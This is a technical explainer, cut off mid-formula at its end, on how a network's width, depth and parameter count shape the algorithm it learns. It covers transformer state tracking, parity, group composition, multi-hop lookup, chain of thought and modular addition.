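# How width, depth and parameter count change which algorithm a neural network learns

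## Network size, and how to tell which algorithm a network learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, using a method called gradient descent, to improve the network's answers on a set of examples. The people who train the network choose the examples, the training method, and the network's size and shape, but not its learned algorithm, which is the procedure the trained network carries out on a new input.

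Often several procedures fit the same training examples equally well. A memorising solution stores the training answers in the weights. A generalising solution computes the rule behind them, so it also gets unseen examples right. Shortcuts exploit some regularity in the training data and may fail where it no longer holds. Which of these a network learns depends on the data, the random starting weights and, in some cases, the size of the network. The effect of size varies from task to task, and some of the published findings are disputed.

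### What a transformer computes

Most of the networks in this line of research are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding table converts each token into a list of numbers. The transformer keeps one list for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any point is the original embedding plus everything the components have added so far.

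Attention is the component that moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query and compares it with a key at every position it may draw on, which in a language model means that position and earlier ones. It turns the match scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to add up information from those positions. An attention module usually runs several of these operations in parallel, called heads.

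An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the list of numbers at that position, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function such as replacing every negative number with zero, and compresses the result back to the original length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mostly routing and combining information across positions, and MLP blocks as transforming that information and often retrieving facts.

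A layer is one attention module followed by one MLP block. Leaving out some rescaling steps, with h for the stream, layer number k computes:

h′ = h(k−1) + Attention(h(k−1))

h(k) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP block works on a stream that already contains the attention output, and the next layer works on the sum of both.

### Width, depth and parameter count

Width is the number of values the stream holds at each position. (In a plain network with no residual stream, it is the number of neurons in a layer.) Depth is the number of layers applied one after another. Parameter count is the total number of trained weights, and for a standard transformer a short formula approximates it:

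parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width²

The 12 comes from counting matrix entries. Attention uses four matrices (query, key, value and output), each with width² entries across all heads. The MLP block uses two, one to expand and one to compress, each with 4 × width² entries. The total is (4 + 8) × width² = 12 × width². *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula for its comparisons. The formula leaves out the embedding table.

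A transformer with 12 layers of width 768 has about 7.1 million weights per layer, or about 85 million across all its layers. The smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family had this shape and a listed size of 125 million; embeddings account for the other 40 million or so. A transformer with 3 layers of width 1,536 also has about 85 million weights across its layers, because doubling the width makes each layer four times as large and there are a quarter as many layers.

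The formula is still reasonably accurate for newer designs. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, which has 36 layers of width 2,048. The formula gives 1.81 billion parameters against a stated 1.9 billion, and the gap comes from a variant of the MLP block with three matrices instead of two.

The two 85-million-parameter networks differ greatly in how many dependent steps, meaning steps that need the result of an earlier one, they can do in one pass. Suppose the prompt lists who reports to whom in a company and the question is who sits five levels above a given employee. Each lookup after the first needs the result of the one before it. If each layer can do one lookup, the 12-layer network can finish the chain in one pass and the 3-layer network cannot, however wide its layers are. Extra width lets a layer do more lookups in parallel, but these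 lookups have to happen in order.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, formalize this by breaking a network's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers and measuring the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, so doubling the width adds only one round to each such sum. Doubling the number of layers doubles the whole chain. For a transformer with L layers, width D and T tokens of text, the chain grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D). Their upper bound is 4,490 operations for Google's Gemma 3 model with about 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the 27-billion version, so the bound is roughly 2.6 times as large for 27 times the parameters. These bounds limit the length of a chain of elementary arithmetic,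 and we can infer little from them about how many steps of reasoning either model performs.

A network can get around the limit in two ways. If it is wide enough, it could store the answer to every possible input in a table, which needs hardly any depth, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables by definition. The practical way is to write out intermediate results as text, known as chain of thought, because each new token starts another full pass through the layers.

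Depth and width also affect accuracy, which is a separate question from which algorithm a network learns. In 2020, Levine and colleagues disputed the view that total size is nearly all that matters. They proved for a simplified transformer that extra layers have an overwhelming advantage up to a threshold depth that grows with the logarithm of the width, after which depth and width help about equally. The networks they trained, with 6 to 48 layers, showed the same transition, and also that a network can be too deep for its number of parameters. More recently, Li and colleagues trained two models with 1.01 billion parameters each, one with 36 layers and one with 9 wider layers, and the deeper one scored consistently higher on benchmarks. But benchmark scores are a poor guide to the learned algorithm, because two networks can reach the same score with different algorithms, or different scores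 by running the same algorithm more or less precisely.

### Two procedures, one training set

Suppose the task is to output the largest number in a list, and every list in the training data is in increasing order, such as 2, 5, 7 or 1, 4, 9. "Output the largest number" and "output the last number" both give the right answer on every training example, so more training data of this kind cannot distinguish them. On the list 7, 2, 5, the first procedure outputs 7 and the second outputs 5.

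In the experiments of *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), two lengths within each training sequence are always equal, so a rule that uses only position reaches 100% training accuracy but fails when the lengths differ. The paper's theorems show that training avoids this shortcut if the training data are diverse enough.

The inputs that reveal which algorithm a network learned need only be rare in the training data, not absent. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, in most experiments lists of 16 different whole numbers. Every trained network they analysed sorted lists of the training length perfectly. They then removed the second attention layer from each network. In some networks nothing changed, so the first attention layer had been doing all the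 sorting. In the others accuracy fell to about zero. With both layers in place, the networks that needed both also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, but the one-layer sorters did not.

The cause was numbers that lie close together. Neighbours in the sorted order are usually far apart in a random list of 16 drawn from a large range, but they are close together in a long list. The one-layer sorters could not sort a scrambled run of consecutive integers even when the list was short, but such lists almost never came up in training, so the flaw didn't hurt their performance there.

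These networks were all the same size and differed only in their starting weights. The extra stage does not always improve performance. On the task of finding the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed, and the networks that relied on one attention layer did better on longer lists.

### Three ways to tell them apart

The easiest method is a distinguishing test, which means running the network on inputs for which the candidate algorithms give different answers. These inputs usually lie outside the training distribution. For sorting, the long lists and the runs of consecutive integers are both inputs of this kind.

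Held-out examples from the training distribution do not show which algorithm a network learned. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained two-layer transformers to work out which points in a random 20-point graph are connected, directly or through other points. They were nearly perfect on new graphs of the same random kind, but got almost none exactly right when the graphs were made of two separate chains, or of two groups in which every point links to every other point in its group. More layers did not help.

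Such a test depends on the experimenter guessing which other procedures the network might be using, then finding inputs that would expose them. Even identical answers on every input could come from different internal computations, as Barez and colleagues point out. Failures can also mislead. Many transformers label each token with its absolute position, and such a network fails on inputs longer than those it was trained on, whatever sorting method it has learned, because it was never trained on the later positions. Gatmiry and colleagues left out position labels for this reason.

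The second method compares the network's outputs with reference predictors, formulas that behave exactly as each candidate procedure would. Researchers have used it heavily on in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. In one experiment by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network must predict the next ball. A memorising predictor works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from and answers accordingly. A generalising predictor ignores the known urns and goes by the proportions in the sequence itself, with a small correction for short sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues then compute

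relative distance = (r + 1) / 2, where r = (distance to generaliser − distance to memoriser) / (distance between the two)

which is 0 for a network that matches the generaliser and 1 for one that matches the memoriser.

With few urns, networks trained for a long time ended near 1 (memorising). With many urns, they stayed near 0 (generalising) for much longer. At intermediate numbers, some generalised at first and later drifted towards memorising, and a weighted average of the two predictors fit these cases. Widening the MLP blocks made networks memorise under a larger range of conditions. These results did not require inspecting the networks' weights.

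The score can mislead if the references leave out the algorithm the network learned. A network running a third algorithm equally far from both references would score 0.5, the same as an even mixture, so the absolute distances matter too. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) needs four references for sequences in which each state depends on the one before: a memorising and a generalising predictor, each in one version that uses only how often states occur and another that uses which state follows which. When there are very many training urns, the memorising and generalising predictors give nearly the same answers, so closeness to one is little evidence against the other.

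The third method is to inspect the network's weights and its activations, the values it computes on a particular input. This includes checking which positions attention draws on, and also intervening by deleting a component or by forcing a value and seeing whether the output follows. Gatmiry and colleagues did all of these. When they forced the second attention layer of a two-stage sorter onto a number they chose, the network output that number nearly every time. This is much better evidence than a pattern in a plot because it shows that the layer controls the answer.

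Inspecting a network's internals can produce more than one explanation that passes the tests, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to search exhaustively, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several different subsets of the neurons reproduced the output perfectly. Two incompatible sequences of logical operations both passed the standard intervention test with a perfect score, each in more than one place in the network. In large models, an analysis may also find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of only one token at a time.

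The methods have different weaknesses, so the more convincing studies use at least two of them. Length tests and interventions inside the network both support the sorting result.

### How size could change the outcome

A network can be too small to represent a solution. If a procedure needs more steps, each depending on the last, than the layers allow, no setting of the weights can carry it out, and training can only produce a different solution. The standard test case is tracking the state of an automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each symbol it reads.

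Network size can also change how fast each solution is learned. A network may be able to learn either of two solutions, but training usually stops at a preset point, and the solution that develops first can fit the data well enough to leave little pressure to learn the other. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) finds that increasing a model's size speeds up memorising more than generalising, and that small transformers with ample capacity to memorise often generalise straight away instead.

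Or size can change which solution is cheaper under weight decay, a penalty on large weights that training adds to the error it is trying to reduce:

total loss = error on the training data + α × ½ × (sum of all squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a solution efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Under weight decay, training gradually moves weight towards the more efficient solution even after the network fits every example. A rule costs the same however many examples it covers, while a memorised table gets more expensive with each new entry, so the rule tends to win on large datasets.

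They used this to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. They argued that the memorising solution forms first and is eventually replaced by the generalising one, which is slower to learn but incurs a smaller weight penalty. In a small simulation, the delay disappeared when they gave both solutions the same learning speed, and the network never generalised when they gave the generalising solution the larger penalty. The strength of the penalty also matters in practice, since *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports grokking only within a narrow range of strengths. Width can affect which solution has the smaller penalty, because the weights a solution needs depend on how many neurons implement it, and adding neurons need not reduce the penalty equally for both.

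Changing how a network is trained can help distinguish these possibilities. If a solution is impossible at a given size, neither longer training nor a new random start will produce it. If size only affects how quickly the network learns each solution, longer training may change which one it learns. If weight decay causes the preference, training without it should remove the preference. Impossibility is the hardest to establish in practice, because a network that never finds a solution may still be able to represent it, and only a proof can rule that out. A single run at each size is also weak evidence, since the sorting networks had identical dimensions and still learned two different algorithms.

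## Tracking a state with too few layers

State tracking is a good test of whether a network has enough layers for an algorithm, because it is easy to count the steps the task takes. The machine behind the task, a semiautomaton, has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, and a transition rule that gives the next state for every pair of current state and symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the rule as

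q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t))

where q(t) is the state after t symbols, σ(t) is symbol number t, and δ is the rule.

The parity machine has two states, even and odd. The symbol 1 switches the state and 0 leaves it unchanged, so the machine ends in the odd state exactly when the input contains an odd number of ones. A machine for walking along a corridor has one state per square and two symbols, left and right. A move into a wall leaves the state unchanged. A Rubik's Cube is also a semiautomaton, with the arrangements of the cube as states and the face turns as symbols.

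### One step per symbol

The task is to give the state after every symbol, and the obvious procedure is to apply the rule once per symbol. Each application needs the result of the one before, so T symbols take T sequential steps. A recurrent neural network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a running summary, can do this. A transformer with T layers can too, with layer t computing the state after symbol t.

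Suppose the transformer has L layers, fewer than the T symbols in its input. At one transition per layer, it gets only as far as symbol L. Storing the answers for whole blocks of symbols in tables is also impractical. With 8 possible symbols and an input of length 100, ten layers could each process ten symbols, but each table would need 8¹⁰ entries, over a billion. So if a shallow network of ordinary width tracks the state over long inputs, it must be doing much of the work in parallel.

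Liu and colleagues call such a solution a shortcut, which they define as one whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. A shortcut can be correct on every input, but the shortcuts that training finds may not be correct outside the training distribution.

### Parity in eight steps, three steps or one

For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the step-by-step procedure starts in the even state and goes through odd, even, even, odd, odd, odd, even, odd. That takes eight steps, and the answer is odd.

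Merging finds the parity of the eight bits 11010011 in three rounds. The first round splits them into the pairs (1,1), (0,1), (0,0) and (1,1) and computes the parity of every pair at the same time. With even written as 0 and odd as 1, the results are 0, 1, 0, 0. The second round pairs these to give 1, 0, and the third gives 1, so the parity is odd. An input twice as long needs only one more round.

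Counting can do it in one layer. An attention head that puts equal weight on all eight positions computes the share of ones, 5/8, and since the position gives the length, this amounts to a count of 5. The MLP block then needs to know only that 5 is odd. Write s for the count and (x)₊ for the usual nonlinear function of an MLP block, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

f(s) = s − 2(s−1)₊ + 2(s−2)₊ − 2(s−3)₊ + … − 2(s−7)₊

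is 1 for every odd count up to 8 and 0 for every even one. For a count of 5 it gives 5 − 8 + 6 − 4 + 2 = 1. The function is a zigzag line, and each neuron supplies one of its bends.

Counting can fail on inputs with more than eight ones because the zigzag stops at its last bend. The formula gives −1 for a count of 9 and −2 for 10, and it keeps falling in a straight line. If the network treats anything above one half as odd, it will call every count above 8 even, which is wrong for 9, 11, 13 and so on. Training on inputs of length 8 never corrects this because no such input has more than eight ones. A count that is possible but very rare in training has nearly the same problem. Liu and colleagues point out that a periodic activation function, such as a sine, would remove the need to store each count separately, but standard transformers do not use one.

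Merging does not have this weakness, because each merge combines two parities, and there are only four possible pairs however long the input is. The number of layers limits how long an input merging can handle. Three rounds of merging cover eight symbols, and a ninth requires a fourth round.

### How few layers are enough

Merging is easy for parity because the parity of a block of symbols does not depend on what came before it. It is harder in the corridor, where a block's effect depends on the walker's square at the start of the block. The solution is to merge tables instead of states, where each table gives the ending square for every starting square. In a corridor with squares 0, 1 and 2, "right" is the table 0→1, 1→2, 2→2, and "left" is 0→0, 1→0, 2→1. Doing "right" and then "left" gives 0→0, 1→1, 2→1. Merging any number of moves also gives a table with three entries. The machine can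 compute these tables in parallel because they don't depend on the starting square.

Liu and colleagues use this to prove that a transformer can track the state of any semiautomaton over T symbols with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of T and a width that grows at most with the square of the number of states. An input of 100 symbols takes seven rounds of merging. Their proof uses a somewhat unusual transformer whose weights depend on the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) later removed these restrictions in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. They constructed a more standard transformer that needs 4 × ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 5 layers, or 33 layers for 100 symbols. They also constructed a version that handles inputs of any length by repeating the same block of eight layers.

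Many machines do not need a depth that grows with the input. One example is a marker that has a position on a ring and a direction. The symbol "advance" moves it one place in its current direction, and "reverse" flips the direction. The order of the symbols matters, because advance, reverse, advance brings the marker back to where it started, while advance, advance, reverse leaves it two places away. Two counting layers are still enough. The first counts the reversals before each position, and whether that count is even or odd gives the direction. The second adds +1 or −1 for each advance, depending on the direction, and takes the remainder after dividing by the size of the ring.

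A theorem that Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 generalizes this construction. It shows that a finite machine can be broken down into simple parts, each of which may depend on the ones before it. For a large class of machines, called solvable, the only parts are counters like those above and memory units that store the latest value written to them. One transformer layer can implement a counter by adding things up, or a memory unit by attending to the most recent write. Because the number of parts in a row depends on the number of states and not on the length of the input, Liu and colleagues can prove that a transformer of constant depth can track the state of any solvable machine. However, one term in the width their proof uses grows doubly exponentially with the number of states, and the theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists without giving a practical way to find it.

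Adding up a walker's moves along a corridor gives the wrong position if some of them run into a wall. But no move has failed since the walker's last visit to either end, so the network only has to find that visit and add up the moves after it. A two-layer transformer can do this for a corridor of any length if it can take the maximum of several values. Otherwise, it needs either an MLP whose width grows exponentially with the corridor's length or a depth that grows logarithmically with it.

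For machines that are not solvable, the merging construction is probably close to the best possible. The standard example is the group A₅, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The task is to multiply a sequence of these, which means finding the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing them all in order. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of constant depth and polynomial width can do this for long inputs unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can take majority votes over any number of inputs. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with gates that take only a few inputs each. Most researchers expect that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

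### What training finds

These theorems show that the solutions exist, but training might still fail to find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 semiautomata. The networks had to give the state at every position in random sequences of 100 symbols. Each network saw at most about a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so memorising the answers could not work. The researchers trained 20 networks for each task and depth, and reported the best and median results.

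The best network passed 99% accuracy on every task. Since none had more than 16 layers for 100 symbols, one transition per layer could not explain this. The depth it took varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | Fewest layers at which the best of 20 networks passed 99% | Median accuracy at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| Matching two kinds of bracket, nested up to four deep | 1 | 98.8% |
| Corridor with 9 squares | 2 | 100% |
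| Adding modulo 5 | 2 | 62.7% |
| Marker with a direction on a ring of 4 | 3 | 99.7% |
| A₅ (60 rearrangements of five objects) | 7 | 77.2% |
| A₄ (12 rearrangements of four objects) | 10 | 74.1% |
| S₅ (all 120 rearrangements of five objects) | 13 | 91.2% |

Tasks that need only memory were the easiest, and the larger groups in which order matters were the hardest. This roughly agrees with the theory, except that A₄ took more layers to learn than A₅, even though A₄ is solvable and is contained in A₅, which is not solvable. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the A₅ networks got more information from each training label, since A₅ has 60 possible states and A₄ has 12.

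On many tasks, the best network did much better than the median one. The best two-layer network reached 99.8% on parity, while the median was 83.0%. Some training runs got worse after first improving. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training can find a parallel solution, but much weaker evidence that it does so reliably.

The results also give only limited evidence about which parallel solution the networks learned. In four-layer networks trained on the corridor, a head in the first layer spread its attention evenly over earlier positions, as it would if it were adding up the moves. Heads in the last layer attended to the most recent visits to the ends of the corridor and ignored everything earlier. This pattern closely matches the construction in the proof. But Liu and colleagues did not fully analyse how the networks worked, and they do not claim that the networks learned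 the solutions in their proofs.

### Where the learned shortcuts fail

Parity most clearly tests whether a network counts or follows the step-by-step rule. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, and tested them on sequences of the same length in which the chance of a 1 ranged from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply as this chance moved away from one half. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, had perfect accuracy throughout.

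A network that carries out the transition rule should work equally well however many ones there are, but a network that counts should fail on unusual counts. A 40-symbol sequence with a 90% chance of a 1 at each position has 36 ones on average. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, only about one sequence in 11 million has 36 or more. Accuracy on the test sequences did fall as the number of ones moved away from what was typical in training.

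The networks did worse on low counts than on high ones, which counting alone does not explain. Low counts usually occur near the start of a training sequence, so a network may learn to associate them with early positions and fail when one occurs near the end. Randomly shifting the position labels during training considerably improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation.

The networks' accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than the length 40 they were trained on, up to length 128, for both parity and bracket matching. This was partly because they had never seen the later position labels. Using random shifts to cover these labels, or removing position labels entirely, helped but did not solve the problem. LSTMs handled all of these lengths well.

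When the training data gave the state at only some positions, LSTMs still learned to multiply sequences of permutations from S₅, but transformers got much worse as the labels became sparser. The transformers still learned parity with sparse labels. When the labels gave only partial information about the state at every position, such as which bracket was on top of the stack, the transformers' best accuracy was still at least 99.6%.

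Liu and colleagues solved this by combining a scratchpad with a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby positions. With a scratchpad, the network writes down the state after each symbol and reads it back, so it needs only one transition per pass. In training, the input alternates between symbols and correct states, and at test time the network fills in the states itself. The scratchpad alone was not enough, because the network could ignore the written states and go on counting, and it did not improve performance on longer inputs. With both changes, the transformers were perfect on inputs with unusual shares of ones and on longer inputs. But they lost the advantage of a shallow network, because reading 100 symbols now took about 100 passes.

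### What a missing layer costs in width

A network can sometimes make up for missing layers by being wider, and several studies have measured how much extra width this takes. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output the product of k elements of a group, given all at once. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. Adding two numbers modulo a fixed number is the k = 2 case for one of the simplest groups.

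They analysed networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and applies a polynomial of degree k to it. To solve the task, the network needs terms that multiply something from all k inputs together. But a neuron's output also contains many other terms, and other neurons have to cancel them. With two inputs,

z₁z₂ = [(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)²] / 4

so the squares of z₁ and z₂ cancel and only their product remains. With k inputs, the corresponding formula uses one neuron for every combination of plus and minus signs, which makes 2ᵏ neurons. For adding modulo p, the width they derive is

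(k + 1) × 2ᵏ⁻¹ × ⌊p/2⌋

or 30 neurons for adding two numbers modulo 10, 480 for five numbers and 28,160 for ten. The 2,205 networks they trained, with 21 group sizes, 21 widths and five sequence lengths, followed this scaling. Networks that were too narrow often still found partial solutions, but training them was unstable.

Extra steps or layers remove the need for exponential width. A recurrent network can multiply the elements one after another in k steps, and a network with about log₂ k layers can multiply them in pairs. In both constructions, the width needed for each multiplication depends on the size of the group and not on k. Marchetti and colleagues built these solutions by hand and did not prove that training finds them, but the recurrent networks they trained developed some of the hand-built solution's structure.

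The exponential width is also specific to the type of neuron studied. With more common neurons, the zigzag formula can compute the parity of k bits using one hidden layer of about k neurons, one for each possible count. This works only when the input can be reduced to a count, which is not possible in groups where order matters.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies multi-hop lookup in strings of letters such as b a e b c a b e b d e a. One hop from the last letter, a, means finding the previous a and reading the letter after it, which is b. The second hop means finding the b before that one and reading the letter after it, which is c. A k-hop task looks like a chain of k lookups that have to happen in order.

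A transformer can follow k hops without using k layers, because each lookup can double the number of hops. Once every position has found where one hop leads, each position can look up its target's target, which gives two hops. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight. Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, with one attention head per layer and constant width. The five-hop chain of managers from the earlier example therefore takes four layers, instead of the five needed with one lookup per layer. They also prove, assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, that a transformer needs a depth of at least the order of log k if its width times its number of heads grows more slowly than k. Recurrent networks do much worse on this task, since they need either k layers or a width that grows with the length of the input.

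The trained networks had 2 to 6 layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters, and they learned up to 16 hops on strings of length 100. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts. Making the networks wider did not change how many layers they needed. Their attention patterns matched the intermediate pointers that the doubling procedure needs, so the networks seem to have learned something close to the solution in the proof.

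For A₅, Merrill and Sabharwal measured the price of depth and width directly. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements of the group. One set of networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, and the other had 6 layers and a width between 128 and 1,024. For each size they took the best network and found the longest length n at which it was still at least 95% accurate. The results fit two lines:

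layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8 (at width 512)

n = 7.2 × log₂ width − 41.7 (at 6 layers)

Doubling the length a network can handle takes about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width adds only about 7 elements. A network with 6 layers and a width of 512 can handle about 23 elements according to either line. Increasing the depth to 24 layers or the width to 1,024 roughly quadruples its parameters, but the deeper network would handle about 310 elements and the wider one about 30. Without the depth, the parameter count is almost no help in predicting how these networks do on A₅.

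The width line is based on only four widths, and both lines describe the best networks that training found. The exact numbers seem to depend on the set-up. The depth line suggests that 100 elements should take about 16 layers, but Liu and colleagues reached 99% accuracy on A₅ at this length with 7 layers. Their symbols came from only 3 of the 60 rearrangements, which may have made the task easier, and they measured accuracy differently.

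### Does a lack of layers force a shortcut?

A network with too few layers to take one transition per layer does not necessarily learn a correct parallel solution. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply up to 128 elements of a group in a single pass, using three groups with 60 elements each. Four-layer networks learned to do this for addition modulo 60, but at this length they did no better than guessing on A₅. The third group, A₄ × Z₅, combines the 12 rearrangements of A₄ with addition modulo 5. It is solvable, so a constant-depth solution exists, but the networks got only a quarter of the answers right.

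A network that worked out only the part of the answer that does not depend on order would be right a quarter of the time. In this group, counting how often each element appears narrows the answer down to one of 15 sets of four elements, and a guess within the set is right one time in four. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, had already found that ordinary transformers failed on long sequences from the same group. So a network with too few layers cannot learn the step-by-step solution, and training can instead find a full shortcut or only the easy part of one.

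Conversely, there is little evidence that having enough layers makes training find the step-by-step solution. If deeper networks made a fixed number of transitions per layer, the length they can handle would grow in proportion to their depth. He and colleagues measured how many elements of A₅ a network could track in one pass when trained with the correct running product as a label at every position. The networks tracked about 8 elements with 2 layers, 30 with 4 layers and 110 with 8 layers. That is about 4, 7.5 and 14 elements per layer, so the deeper networks were doing more in parallel. The depth line that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted implies the same. However, the growth is slower than perfect merging would allow, and neither result identifies the exact procedure.

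All these measurements use inputs with more symbols than the network has layers, because that is where the networks reach their limit. They don't show what a network does with an input short enough for one transition per layer, but there are reasons to doubt that it would learn the step-by-step solution. A standard transformer has separate weights in every layer, so it would have to learn the same rule again in each of T layers to apply it one symbol at a time, whereas a count needs only one layer. In the scratchpad experiment on parity, writing the states down made the step-by-step solution available at any depth, but without the recency bias the networks still did no better on longer inputs. Adding layers did not help in the earlier experiments on graph connectivity either.

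### Writing the steps out

Chain of thought is the practical way around the limit on depth. To multiply a sequence of group elements, the network writes out the running product after each element. Each forward pass then only has to combine the last product with the next element, which a shallow network can do with a stored multiplication table.

Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with chain of thought, which learned all three groups of 60 elements almost perfectly on sequences up to 100 times as long as the number of layers. They also tested transformers that repeat their layers and transformers that could add pause tokens, which give extra positions but no written results. Both did somewhat better than ordinary transformers but still failed on longer sequences.

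They also tested whether the network used the written states. They trained it on sequences that each drew from only part of the group, then tested it on sequences that mixed elements from the whole group. A network that had learned a pattern in the input alone should have trouble with the new mixtures. The transformers with chain of thought handled them perfectly, but the LSTMs did not. On parity, by contrast, written states did not help with longer inputs until the network had a recency bias. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different tests and the written states here came after the whole input instead of alternating with it.

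Zhang and colleagues then looked inside the network by replacing one component's output with its output from a different sequence and measuring how much the answer changed. The components that mattered most were the first MLP block at the position of the next element and the last few MLP blocks at the position of the latest written state. Attention heads mattered little. The researchers could match 90% of the neurons in the last MLP block to a particular state, with each neuron active mainly for the pairs of previous state and next element that lead to that state. This is close to what a stored transition table should look like. They note that their test on new mixtures rules out some shortcuts but not all, which is why the evidence from inside the network matters.

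He et al. tested the same thing by removing the written steps. Their four-layer transformers multiplied sequences of up to 128 elements of A₅ perfectly with chain of thought. When they replaced the text with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing gives (1.7%). They also trained networks further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. On sequences of 32 elements, these networks got 71% to 80% with the steps and did no better than guessing without them.

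They also trained networks to write only every second or fourth running product, or even fewer, so that each pass had to combine several elements. Only the networks that wrote every product learned the task. The others may have failed because they got fewer labels. Limited depth does not obviously explain the failure, since a four-layer network can track about 30 elements in one pass when it is trained on the running product at every position.

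A few written steps are also not a replacement for a few layers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if its number of written steps grows only logarithmically with input length, while the same growth in layers is enough for any semiautomaton. For multi-hop lookup, Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer needs about one written step per hop unless it is very wide. A layer updates every position at once, whereas a written step adds one token, so the merging procedure makes much less progress per written step than per layer.

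Large language models also need to write out their steps on this task. In one experiment, He and colleagues described the A₅ task to Alibaba's Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object. When it could write out its reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without written reasoning, no model from 4 to 32 billion parameters got above 3% at any length. They scored just as low on addition modulo 60, which is easy to do in parallel, and on inputs of only four steps, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the reason. The models had to look up each rotation in a long table in the prompt, and they had not been trained to do this in one pass.

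## Modular addition at different widths

A network needs only one layer to add two numbers and take the remainder, so depth does not limit which algorithm it can learn here. Networks of very different widths get every answer right, but researchers disagree about whether they all use the same algorithm, and therefore about what width changes.

Modular addition means adding two numbers, a and b, and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modular addition is the standard task for studying grokking. Most of the experiments below use the modulus 59, so there are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions. The network reads a and b as two tokens, computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 59 possible answers, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

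### Numbers on a circle

The embedding table starts out random, and training often arranges the numbers in circles. On one circle, the number a sits at the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go round in order, like the hours on a clock face. With k = 17, each number sits 17 places further round than the one before. The neighbours of 0 are then 7 and 52, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one place more than two full turns of 59. A circle suits the task because going past 58 leads back to 0. An embedding with 128 values has room for several circles of different frequencies.

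Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two ways to get from these circles to the sum. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the first, the Clock algorithm, in a one-layer transformer. It adds the angles of a and b, which gives the angle of a + b. The network stores coordinates and not angles, so it has to use the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

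sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Every term on the right multiplies a value from a by a value from b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that also depend on the input. The last step compares the resulting point with the position of each candidate answer c:

Clock logit for c = cos(w(a + b − c))

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

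The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points, which requires no multiplication. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

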